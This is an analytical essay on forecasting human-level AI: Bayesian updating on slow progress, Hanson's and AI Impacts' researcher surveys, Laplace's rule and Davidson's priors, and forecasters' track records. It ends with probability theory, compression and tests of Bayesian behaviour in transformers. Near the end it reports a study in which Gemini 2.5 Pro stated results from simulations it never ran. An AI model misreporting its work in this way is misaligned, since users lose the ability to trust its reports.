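Suppose that in 2008, before looking at the record of AI programs, someone thinks there is a 25% chance that human-level AI is near, say within thirty years. The odds that it is near rather than far are then 1 to 3. They next estimate how probable a record of slow progress would be if AI is near and if it is far. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

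If the probability that AI is near starts at 25%, the odds are 1 to 3. If a flat record has a probability of 0.6 when AI is near and 0.9 when it is far, observing one multiplies those odds by two-thirds. The odds become 2 to 9, and the probability that AI is near falls to 18%. If a flat record has a probability of only 0.1 when AI is near, and still 0.9 when it is far, the odds are multiplied by one-ninth and become 1 to 27, and the probability falls to about 4%.

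Hardly anyone would dispute the 0.9, because a field a century from its goal would probably look slow. People disagree about how likely a field thirty years from its goal is to look slow too. Someone who thinks small innovations add up expects a field that close to show broad competence already, and so picks a probability of something like 0.1. Someone who thinks the contributions of a mind's parts multiply picks 0.6 or more.

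The prerequisites argument is a reason to pick the higher number, but that only keeps the probability that AI is near from falling. If a flat record has a probability of 0.9 whether AI is near or far, the ratio is 1 and the probability that AI is near stays at 25%. Slow progress alone could raise it above 25% only if a flat record were more probable when AI is near than when it is far, and nobody in the 2008 exchange gave a reason to believe that. Otherwise, the rise would have to come from separate evidence. For example, if signs that other sciences had supplied the parts were twice as probable with AI near as with AI far, they would turn odds of 2 to 9 into 4 to 9, or about 31%.

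Each slow decade counts as fresh evidence only if the decades are independent. In that case, five decades with a likelihood ratio of two-thirds each would give a combined ratio of about 0.13, which lowers a probability of 25% to 4%. But if a single missing part held the field back throughout, one slow decade made the next almost certain, and the later decades add little evidence.

### Asking researchers how far they have come

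Hanson proposed a more direct way to estimate a date, the fractional-progress method. It involves asking researchers what share of the way to human level their subfield covered in a known period, then extrapolating to the time needed for the whole distance.

In 2012, after a conference on probability in AI, Hanson gave his own guess in *AI Progress Estimate* that the field, in the areas he knew best, had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from its abilities twenty years earlier to human level. He saw no noticeable acceleration. He thought progress could even be said to have slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other attendees with twenty years' experience roughly agreed.

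The demonstration that impressed Hanson most was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something salient in the video. Hanson considered this good work on a very hard problem.

If a field covers 10% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years, the rest will take another 180 years at the same rate. If it covers only 5%, the rest will take 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries. Over the next five years, he asked researchers he met at conferences and private events the same question. The last column below extends each answer in a straight line from the year he recorded it.

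| Subfield | Respondent and year | Covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | steady | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | steady | 180 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | no answer | over 1,980 |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | no answer | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level | no answer | 0 |
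| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slower | 380 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower | 180 |
| No particular subfield | Margaret Boden, 2015 | 5% | no answer | 380 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Natural language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster | 180 |
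| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | no answer | over 3,980 |

Peter Norvig's 2014 answer does not fit in the table. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from not usable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go. A user would call that change enormous, but we can infer little from it about how far AI still was from human level.

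AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, has published two accounts of these answers, which differ on how many respondents saw progress accelerate. The summary in *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports only one, but the table beneath it marks four. The later *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* also counts four, along with three who saw a steady pace, two who saw slowing and six who gave no answer. Hanson's own post confirms the four. Only Dollar had reported acceleration before July 2015, so AI Impacts probably wrote the summary early and did not update it as more answers came in.

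From July 2015 on, all three people who commented on the pace said it had accelerated within the previous five years. The sample is small, but their answers suggest that the pace changed at about the time Hanson was making his first estimate, too late for the twenty-year averages of 2012 to show much of the change.

### What a small acceleration does to the answer

Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, and its yearly gain doubles every ten years. It covered 3.3% in the first decade and 6.7% in the second. It will cover 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3% in the next three, which takes the total just past 100%. The field therefore needs about 30 more years, compared with 180 if it continued at its average pace so far. If it had covered only 5% in those twenty years, it would need about 39 more years with the same doubling, compared with 380 at its average pace.

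Even a gentler acceleration makes a large difference. If the yearly gain takes the full twenty years to double, the field covers 4.1% in the first decade and 5.9% in the second, and about 49 years remain, compared with 180 at a steady pace. To notice this acceleration, a researcher would have to tell from memory that the decades brought 4.1% and 5.9% rather than 5% each, and nobody can measure this quantity. A report of "no noticeable acceleration" is therefore compatible with either estimate.

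A forecaster who projects the doubling forward is also guessing. Fields run out of easy discoveries, and two of Hanson's respondents thought progress in theirs was slowing. If the yearly gain halved every ten years instead, a field that had covered 10% would never get beyond about 13%.

### A larger survey, with much shorter answers

In 2016, AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers using a version of Hanson's question. Respondents named their subfield, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. AI Impacts divided the years worked by that fraction, subtracted the years worked, and expressed the remainder as years from 2020. The same calculation turns a 5% answer given to Hanson in 2012 into 372 years, which is also the median for all his respondents.

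| Group | Responses | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents, 2012 to 2017 | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in subfield | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in subfield | 69 | 24 |

Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating. The respondents' median of 36 years matched the median answer to a direct question about the date, though other wordings of that question gave less consistent results.

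Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts that he had asked only people with at least twenty years of experience in their field. Applying the same filter to the 2016 survey raised the median implied wait from 36 years to 142. The 142-year figure comes from only eight people, but in the larger groups too, researchers with more experience gave answers that implied longer waits.

AI Impacts offers two explanations for the gap between veterans and newcomers. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that newcomers had seen only the fast years, or newcomers may have overrated what they had seen. The accelerating field described above gives some idea of how much the first can explain. Someone who had been there for all twenty years would extrapolate to 180 more. Someone who joined halfway through would have seen the field cover about 7% of the remaining distance in ten years, and would extrapolate to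 about 135 more. The true answer in that example is 30, so both estimates are far too long, but they are much closer to each other than the survey's figures, which were 142 years for veterans and 24 for newcomers. Either progress accelerated much faster than a doubling every ten years, or newcomers overrated it, or both.

The two surveys also covered different subjects. Hanson's included knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, which were missing from the 2016 answers. A survey restricted to machine-learning researchers may leave out problems their methods cannot solve. AI Impacts found a shorter median wait for machine learning as a whole (32 years) than for narrow subfields (44), which is odd if the whole includes the parts. But it gives the sizes of these two groups as 69 and 70, a total of 139, when it used only 107 responses, so this comparison deserves little weight.

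### A percentage of what?

Extrapolating a date requires measuring how far a program is from human performance, and there is no agreed unit for that distance. For example, a speech recogniser might get 40% of words wrong at first and 20% wrong twenty years later, while a human transcriber gets 5% wrong. Measured in percentage points, the program has covered 20 of the 35 points and would need 15 more years at the same pace. Measured in halvings of the error rate, it has completed one of three and would need 40 more years.

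The choice of measure can also make a goal look further away than it is. Suppose a store of knowledge doubles every ten years and has to reach 1,024 times its original size. After twenty years it has quadrupled, which is 0.3% of the way by number of facts. Extending that progress in a straight line puts the finish about 6,800 years away. But the store has completed two of the ten doublings it needs, and the remaining eight will take 80 years.

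If human-level AI needs a huge number of small innovations of similar importance, as Hanson thought, a percentage can mean the share already found. If it needs a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky thought, it is much less clear what a researcher means by 5%. The method therefore assumes an answer to a good part of what the two men disagreed about.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson defended the method against the simpler one of asking researchers for a date. He granted that they usually say 40 or 50 years. But when asked in a survey when most people would lose their jobs, researchers gave much later dates, even though machines that can do everything more cheaply should take those jobs. He attributed the gap to people neglecting messy details when they think about something abstract and distant. A researcher who has worked on the same problems for twenty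 years knows which of them have seen no progress.

This is a decent reason to trust veterans about the obstacles, but it does not provide the missing unit. A list of old obstacles is also a poor guide to the date if one new method removes many of them together. Hanson said that the projection works only while the field stays in similar conditions, with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. A forecaster therefore has to judge separately whether those conditions are about to change in an important way.

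### Which subfields count

Constraint satisfaction had passed human level before Hanson's survey began, while robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to it in twenty years. The estimated date for human-level AI depends heavily on how one combines these answers. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If every subfield has to get there, the date depends on the slowest one, and extrapolating Husfeldt's answer in a straight line gives a date almost four thousand years away. AI Impacts also mentions that a few subfields might be enough for people to call the result AGI, and that some necessary subfields may not exist yet.

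Hanson asked about each field as people conceived it twenty years earlier, to avoid making the past look better by picking the subfields that did well. This is a sound rule, but it can miss an important advance if that advance is a general learning method that belongs to none of the old subfields. Researchers in each subfield would report slow progress until somebody applied the method to their problem, and the survey would not record progress on the method itself.

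### Smooth or lumpy progress

The chance of human-level AI in the next few decades depends on how progress arrives as well as on the average wait. Suppose the average wait is two hundred years. If progress comes all at once and is equally likely to come in any year, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 13% over 28 years. If progress is smooth, the wait might be two hundred years give or take 10%, and the chance over 28 years is practically zero.

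In the 2019 interview, Hanson argued for something close to the smooth picture. Most innovation consists of many small steps and a few larger ones. Citations to research papers follow the same pattern in every field, and the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly evenly over time. He thought a constant yearly chance was too high for AI, because experienced researchers could roughly tell that they were not close to human-level AI.

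Hanson's evidence is about the size of innovations. It largely rules out the idea that human-level AI was only one brilliant paper away in 2008. But if the contributions of a mind's parts multiply together, general ability can still jump while innovations arrive at an even pace.

### Counting the failures

Another group of forecasts is based only on the number of years in which researchers tried and failed to build human-level AI, not on how far the field has come.

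The classic tool is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced by asking whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N failures in a row, the probability of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2), as if one imaginary success and one imaginary failure had been added to the record. The probability that the next m years all fail as well is (N + 1)/(N + m + 1).

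Human-level AI was not achieved in the 52 years from the Dartmouth workshop to 2008. Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the following year at 1 in 54. The probability of another 28 years of failure is 53/81, so the chance of success by 2036 is about 35%. The chance of success within the next 53 years is 50%. These timelines are rather short for a record of nothing but failure, which is a reason to be suspicious of them.

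The formula's starting probabilities are too high. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of building human-level AI in the first year. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson calculates that it gives 91% for the first ten years, which even the most optimistic person at Dartmouth might have found high. That figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. It drops to 83% if each attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. A later essay, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, applies the rule to a London office tower and gets a 50% chance of collapse in its first year. A forecaster who starts from such figures remains too optimistic even after decades of failure.

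Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) keeps the repeated trials but replaces the 50% with a first-year chance based on other technologies. A prior is a probability held before seeing the evidence, and his is "semi-informative" because it uses general knowledge about research projects but nothing about how AI is going. With his preferred setting for how fast failure should lower the chance, a first-year chance of 1 in X becomes 1/(X + N) for the next year after N failures. The table applies this formula to 2008.

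| First-year chance | Yearly chance after 52 failures | Chance of success in the next 28 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 54 | 35% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 152 | 16% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 352 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,052 | 3% |

Davidson favours the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. He bases this partly on a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He calls all his arguments for the range fairly weak, and thinks people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

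If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300, fifty-two years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.28%, so most of the pessimism was in the starting estimate. Davidson similarly concludes that the 64 years of failure to 2020 are not strong evidence for a low chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who puts that chance very low must either have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or have other evidence. For a veteran like Schank, that evidence would be his sense of how far the field had got.

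Under Laplace's rule, the forecast also depends heavily on the year in which counting begins. Someone might argue that failures before 2000 should count for little, because computers were too weak for a serious attempt. Starting the count in 2000 leaves eight failures by 2008 and raises Laplace's chance of success by 2036 from 35% to 76%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the same change raises the chance only from 7% to 8%.

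Davidson also measures trials in researcher-years and computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing quickly, so more trials fall in the near future, which raises the chance of success. In 2021 he put the overall probability of human-level AI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Some readers have objected to the idea of trials. A commenter on *Limitations* noted that technology improves, so later attempts should succeed more often than earlier ones. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated summary of Davidson's report, thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI with a definite probability, and called the framework useless.

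Davidson partly answers this by testing a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success then starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades it was within a factor of two of his simpler model, because a forecaster who does not know how many steps are left must allow that only one might remain. Someone in 2008 who believed that a mind needs ten parts, but had no idea how many existed, was in a similar position.

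The more serious limitation, which Davidson himself states, is that the framework excludes evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how quickly they are approaching it. Some people consider this the most important evidence. The framework therefore cannot settle the dispute between the veterans and their critics, who disagreed about exactly that. It is useful as a starting point. Seven per cent over 28 years is a reasonable figure for someone who knows only the age of the field, and anyone who wants a very different figure has to explain what else they know.

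### Forecasters' records

Forecasters had been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) assessed their accuracy. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range.

Gaps of fifty years between expert forecasts were common. The most common forecast was that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of 62 expert forecasts, 21 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of 33 forecasts by non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of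 the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had no detectable benefit in forecasting human-level AI. They attributed this to the nature of the task, chiefly because forecasters get almost no feedback. They also distinguish "grind", a lot of work of a known kind, from insight. Project managers can estimate grind quite well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. By this standard, a veteran who bases a date on the many small innovations AI needs must first show that it needs no large ones.

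There are two reasons to be cautious about these data. A forecast can only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed, so the failed group was bound to contain mostly short forecasts. AI Impacts has also published a page titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, which Muehlhauser (2016) cites in an overview of AI timelines, so the exact comparisons may be unreliable.

The sample was also narrow. In a collection of 65 individual forecasts, drawn largely from the same research, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and 23 by people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the original collection worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, and might have found quite different forecasts if they had known different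 people.

In his overview, Muehlhauser noticed that the median forecast had moved later by about a year every year, always staying 10 to 50 years ahead. He suspects that people who have no idea when human-level AI will arrive feel that anything under ten years is too soon without a clear path, and that anything over fifty sounds overconfident. If so, many of these forecasts contained little information about AI. He himself gave only a 70% probability that human-level AI would take between 10 and 120 years.

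### Should early overconfidence count against later forecasts?

The early optimists were wrong, so it seems natural to add some years to what AI researchers predict today. The 1972 survey gives this some support, since 59% of its respondents expected human-level machines by 2022.

The case for permanently adding decades to experts' forecasts of human-level AI is weaker than it looks. The confident forecasts came mostly from a single early wave, and from a few people who knew each other and shared the same theory of intelligence, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to a dozen. Researchers also noticed the mistake. Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier failure had made them cautious. In 1977, John McCarthy guessed that it would take between five and 500 years. Adding decades to forecasts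 by people who have already done so corrects for the same mistake twice.

The record of failed forecasts is also lopsided, because until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts that can have failed are those that predicted it too early. If someone said in 1970 that it would take two hundred years and it arrived in 2040, that forecast would be wrong by 130 years, but the error could not show up before 2040. The record so far would therefore contain only premature forecasts whether or not forecasters as a group lean early.

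So Armstrong and Sotala's advice to become much less certain of any date is better supported than adding a fixed number of years. It applies equally to Simon's ten years for a chess champion and Schank's three generations. It still makes sense to move a date somewhat later when the forecaster, like the founders, is excited about a new method and has tried it only on small problems. This corrects for the error of generalising from toy cases, and one can check whether a forecaster is repeating it.

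## Probability and information theory as a foundation for AI

In his 2008 reply to Schank, Yudkowsky gave two examples of real progress: probability theory and Judea Pearl's work on graphs. Neither had produced a program that, like SHRDLU, seemed to understand English. But while Cyc's staff typed in facts, other researchers replaced rules for recognising words or avoiding rocks with probabilities estimated from data, and their programs kept improving. If any science was supplying parts of a general mind during the slow decades, probability theory is the best candidate.

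### From rules to probabilities

Suppose an expert system has two rules: if the grass is wet, it has probably rained, and if the sprinkler was on, the grass is probably wet. Both are sensible, but a program that chains them will infer that it has rained whenever the sprinkler was on.

Probability theory avoids this mistake. Suppose it rains on 20% of nights and the sprinkler runs on 30%, independently, and that nothing else wets the grass. The grass stays dry on 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of nights, so it is wet on the other 44%. It rains on 20 of every 44 wet nights, so seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 20% to 45%. Learning that the sprinkler was on brings it back to 20%, because the sprinkler would have wet the grass whether or not it rained.

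AI researchers knew this arithmetic in the 1960s, but most thought it impractical. A full table of probabilities for n yes-or-no facts needs 2^n − 1 numbers, which is about a billion for 30 facts. Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, set out a remedy called a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each fact to the facts it directly influences. Each fact needs only a small table giving its probability for every combination of the facts that point to it. If no fact has more than three arrows pointing to it, 240 numbers are enough for all 30.

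This efficiency depends on most facts having few direct influences. In a densely connected network, exact updating can take exponentially long, which is the combinatorial explosion again. People also usually chose the facts and drew the arrows by hand. Bayesian networks greatly improved how programs handled uncertainty, but did much less to solve Lenat's problem of where all the knowledge would come from.

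Speech researchers got further with that problem. In the 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM applied Bayes's rule to speech recognition. Their program multiplied the probability of each candidate sentence by the probability that someone saying it would produce the recorded sound, then chose the sentence with the highest product. If a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" twice as well as "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" fifty times as often, the product for "recognise speech" is 25 times as high, so the program chooses it.

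The group estimated how probable a sentence was by counting how often each word followed the previous two in a large body of text. They called this component a language model. Around 1990, IBM researchers applied the same approach to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. By 2010, statistical methods dominated both fields.

### The car that crossed the desert

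Robotics provided the most public success. In 2004, DARPA held a 142-mile race for driverless cars in the Mojave desert, and every entrant failed within the first few miles. According to Sebastian Thrun's *Toward Robotic Cars*, people often took this as evidence that the technology was not ready. Eighteen months later, four robots finished a 132-mile course within the time limit. Stanley, built by Thrun's team at Stanford, came first.

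Stanley estimated its position with a Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that combines several uncertain readings and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. Its lasers scanned the ground for obstacles, but both the position estimate and any single laser reading could be wrong. The software therefore allowed for these errors when it computed the probability that a spot held an obstacle, and marked the spot as blocked only when that probability passed a threshold.

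Stanley's lasers reached only about 26 metres, too short a distance for stopping at speed. Ten times a second, the car's software noted the colour and texture of the ground that the lasers had just shown to be safe, and looked for similar ground further ahead in the camera image. This meant nobody had to write a definition of a desert road. The camera extended the range to as much as 200 metres and let the car drive at almost 40 miles an hour.

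In *Selling Nonapples*, a November 2008 post, Yudkowsky presented Stanley as a success for Bayesian methods. He contrasted Thrun's approach with that of Rodney Brooks, whose robots combined many simple reflexes and had no central model of the world. Thrun had also written a programming language with probability distributions built in, and used it to program a small mail-delivery robot in 137 lines, when comparable programs usually needed at least a hundred times as much code. A commenter replied that Stanley's team had relied heavily on supervised learning, which trains a program on labelled examples. Another could find no mention of Thrun's language in the team's account of the race.

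Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, credit both machine learning and probabilistic reasoning for the robot's win. Its planner also generated many candidate paths and picked the best, which a symbolic AI researcher of the 1960s would have recognised as search. The victory is weak evidence for anyone's methods, because a favourite from Carnegie Mellon University lost engine power during the race and finished only 11 minutes behind (Robohub, *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures*, 2017). It is better evidence that four robots finished so soon after an earlier race in which every robot failed, and this is a small example of how badly a poor record can predict the next result.

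### Prediction and compression

Claude Shannon's information theory gives an exact way to score a predictor. If a predictor assigns probability p to an outcome beforehand, recording that outcome takes −log2 p bits under an ideal code. An outcome assigned a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, but would take 1 bit if a better predictor had assigned it 1/2.

Arithmetic coding turns this formula into a working compressor. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible next symbols, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that actually comes next, divides that part in the same way, and so on. After three symbols with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining range is 1/64 wide, and it takes about 6 bits to specify a number inside it. A receiver with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the message. A better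 predictor produces smaller files without any change to the rest of the program.

This scoring penalises confident mistakes heavily. A predictor that always gives heads a 90% chance receives a penalty of about 0.15 bits for each head and 3.3 for each tail. On a fair coin its penalty averages 1.74 bits a toss, whereas a prediction of 50% would average exactly 1. This average penalty is called cross-entropy, and engineers minimise it when they train a language model to predict text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the usual way of training a language model therefore amounts to training it to compress.

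"Language Modeling Is Compression" tests language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The figures below are compressed sizes as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the compressor's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general files) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
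| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models, and its parameters are its connection strengths. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract reports even smaller compressed sizes for Chinchilla, 43.4% of the original size for images and 16.4% for speech, but Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures. However, its parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so sending the model along with the file would mean sending 140 times the original data, as the last column shows.

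The small transformer more than doubled the size of the image and speech data. It was trained to minimise the same loss as Chinchilla, so the loss cannot explain why only Chinchilla could handle unfamiliar data. The difference must come from other factors, such as model size and training data.

### Ideal predictors that nobody can run

In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff asked what the best possible predictor would be if one knew nothing about where the data came from. His answer was to consider every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and to trust short programs more than long ones. The probability of a string x is

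M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. To predict the next symbol, one compares M for each possible continuation.

Suppose the data are "01" repeated 500 times. A program that prints "01" forever might be 100 bits long. A program that stores all 1,000 digits, prints them, and then breaks the pattern needs at least about 1,000 bits. The short program gets 2^900 times as much weight, so Solomonoff induction gives a probability very close to 1 that the next digit is 0.

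Solomonoff induction's total loss can exceed that of any other predictor written as a program by at most the program's length in bits. If a predictor q is a program of ℓ(q) bits, Solomonoff's mixture includes q with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so the probability it gives to the data is at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) times the probability q gives. Its total log loss (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the data) is therefore at most q's log loss plus ℓ(q) bits. If q is 1,000 bits long, the difference is at most 1,000 bits in total, even over a billion symbols.

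Nobody can compute M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever print the data. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of M rises towards the true value, but nobody can calculate how far below that value the estimate still is.

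In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction from prediction to action with AIXI, a definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, giving shorter ones more weight as Solomonoff did, and drops those that contradict its experience. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose optimally later. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff induction. The planning would be infeasible even in a fully known world, because with ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, looking twelve steps ahead means considering 10^24 branches.

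Solomonoff induction and AIXI define a goal but leave open how to approach it on a real computer. Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that language models do approach it, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects that view in its title. "Approximation" is a loose word here, because any program that predicts text well will often agree with an ideal predictor, whether or not it works in a similar way. It is more informative to compare a trained network's answers with the ideal answers on problems where the ideal answers can be calculated.

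### Do trained networks update like Bayesians?

There is a mathematical reason to expect trained networks to make roughly Bayesian predictions. Suppose a network is trained on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a different coin with an unknown bias. No predictor can achieve a lower average cross-entropy loss than one that starts with the true mix of coins and applies Bayes's rule after every toss. Minimising this loss therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian predictions, although nobody has programmed Bayes's rule into it. Training is not guaranteed to reach those predictions.

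Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how close small transformers get to ideal prediction. They trained one on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every bias equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the ideal predictor for the first group would put the chance of another head at just under 80%. For the second group, the chance would be 11/12, or about 92%, by Laplace's rule of succession. When they tested both transformers on the 20% and 80% coins, the one trained on such coins used 2.293 fewer bits over 256 tosses than the other. The difference between the two ideal predictors was 2.290 bits.

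In a harder test, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently. After training, the researchers shuffled the symbols' labels without telling the transformer, which made its assumption of independence false. A Bayesian who is certain of a false assumption can never correct it, and the theory predicted a permanent penalty of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the penalty on the test data was 2.299 bits for the ideal predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. I find this more persuasive than the coin result because the transformer made nearly the same error as a Bayesian with the wrong beliefs.

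Size and training mattered when the structure was hard to detect. In one experiment where the labels changed with every sequence, two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a predictor that ignored the hidden pairs, but eight-layer transformers with more training came close to the ideal.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) compared transformers with other kinds of neural network. In one task, a secret rule paired each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. A network that has seen 15 of the pairs should give each of the five remaining outputs a probability of 20%. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible rules, and training covered only 100,000 of them, so memorising the rules could not help. A small transformer's uncertainty was within about a thousandth of a bit of the correct value, while simpler networks of similar size had much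 larger errors. On another task, which required looking up an earlier item by its content, the transformer scored 100% and an LSTM, an older design that reads text one item at a time, scored 0.5%.

All these networks had the same loss and therefore the same Bayesian target. Theorists could have described that target decades earlier, but the theory did not specify the transformer architecture, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

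Researchers also disagree about what happens inside the successful networks. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) describes two accounts, one in which a transformer approximates Bayes's rule and another in which it runs a learned algorithm, such as gradient descent, on the examples it is given. Both accounts can be true. For example, when fitting a straight line with a normal prior and normally distributed errors, a standard algorithm, ridge regression, gives exactly the Bayesian prediction.

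### From toy problems to language models

Real text does not come with a known prior, so the evidence on commercial language models is less clear-cut. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's own probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, it measured how much more probable the model rated the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" for a fan of Jane Austen than for a fan of Shakespeare. It compared this with how far the same sentence moved the model towards Austen when it had to name the speaker's favourite author.

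The correlation between the expected and actual shifts rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion parameters. But the shifts were too small in every model. In the Qwen model, evidence that should have quadrupled the odds only about doubled them on average. The study did not test larger models or models trained further after the initial text prediction. The probability of a string of words may also be a poor measure of a model's beliefs.

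In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer models on an invented science problem. Each model received the starting probabilities of eight fictional protein classes, the probability of every experimental result for each class, and the results so far. It then had to state the updated probabilities. Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models were inaccurate after a few experiments. The three that could reason step by step became almost exact when allowed to.

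They also made a version that no formula could solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the calculation correctly, but it reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner. Results are worse in long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates in games moved further from Bayes's rule as play went on.

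The toy transformers produced Bayesian predictions directly, as a result of training, whereas the reasoning models applied Bayes's rule by writing out the steps. They probably learned the rule from the many textbooks and web pages that explain it. This ability is useful, but it is poor evidence that language models' underlying computation is Bayesian, since the same models failed when they had to answer immediately.

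### How much credit the theory deserves

Engineers have not built a general mind as an explicit Bayesian reasoner, although one could have read the optimists of 2008 as expecting them to. Nobody writes down a prior over hypotheses for a language model, and the model contains no diagram of named facts like Pearl's.

The dates also fit poorly with the prerequisites argument, which depends on the parts having arrived during the stall. Shannon published in 1948 and Solomonoff between 1960 and 1964, before most of the stall. Bayesian networks, the best-known new theory, did arrive during the slow decades, but today's language models do not use them and rely mostly on older theory. The important exception is the work of Jelinek's group, which in those decades trained programs on large amounts of text to predict the next word and scored them by how well they predicted. Modern systems took this method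 directly from that work.

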